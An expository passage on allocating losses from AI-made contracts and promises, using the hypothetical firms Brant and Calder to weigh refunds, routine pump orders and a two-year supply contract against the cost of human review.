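Compensation can preserve much of a quotation's value. Suppose Brant turns down the rival's offer of $910 per pump, Calder cancels, and Brant has to pay $1,000 per pump. If Calder pays Brant the $90 difference on each pump, Brant is no worse off than if it had chosen the rival. Calder then has a reason to cancel only when the mistake would cost it more than $90 per pump.

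### A refund, a routine order and a two-year contract

Suppose a shop's chatbot promises a customer a $200 refund that its policy doesn't allow. The customer can't easily check the promise, and suing over $200 is rarely worthwhile, so almost any excuse would let the shop keep the money. The shop should pay unless the customer lied or manipulated the chatbot. Requiring human approval for each refund would make little sense, because at Calder's assumed error and detection rates, a $40 review would prevent an average loss of 80 cents. A limit on total refunds matters more, because the same mistake with 50,000 customers would cost $10 million.

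Consumers who use their own shopping systems need different treatment from companies, because they have less control over the software and can't negotiate with its provider. If users always bore their systems' errors, a shopper whose assistant bought the wrong heater would have to keep it. Clemens wants consumers to keep their right to dispute payments when they authorise an AI system to buy for them. Someone else must then pay, and Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* warns that it may be the retailer.

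For a routine order of twenty pumps, both companies can check prices with software, and they deal with each other often, so each should normally be held to what its system agrees, except for obvious errors. If they want more protection, they can add a precise cancellation rule to their framework contract. Requiring a human to check every order would remove most of the benefit of automation, and letting a company out of an order because its system behaved unpredictably would leave Brant unsure whether its pumps were coming.

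The case for a human decision is strongest in a long supply contract, such as forty pumps a month for two years at a total price of $960,000. The two sides may negotiate delivery penalties, price increases and rights to cancel, which a price check can't assess. Suppose one such negotiation in twenty leaves a flaw that would cost Calder $150,000, and a review by its lawyer would catch four flaws out of five. The review would save Calder $6,000 on average, so Calder should pay $2,000 for it and accept a day's delay, which hardly matters over two years.

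Brant can also protect itself by asking for a signature from a named director, since few buyers would expect a chatbot to agree to such a contract on its own. A law requiring that signature would be a small burden on both companies. But if the companies had expressly agreed that their systems could make long contracts, there would be less reason for the law to interfere, because each would have knowingly accepted the risk.
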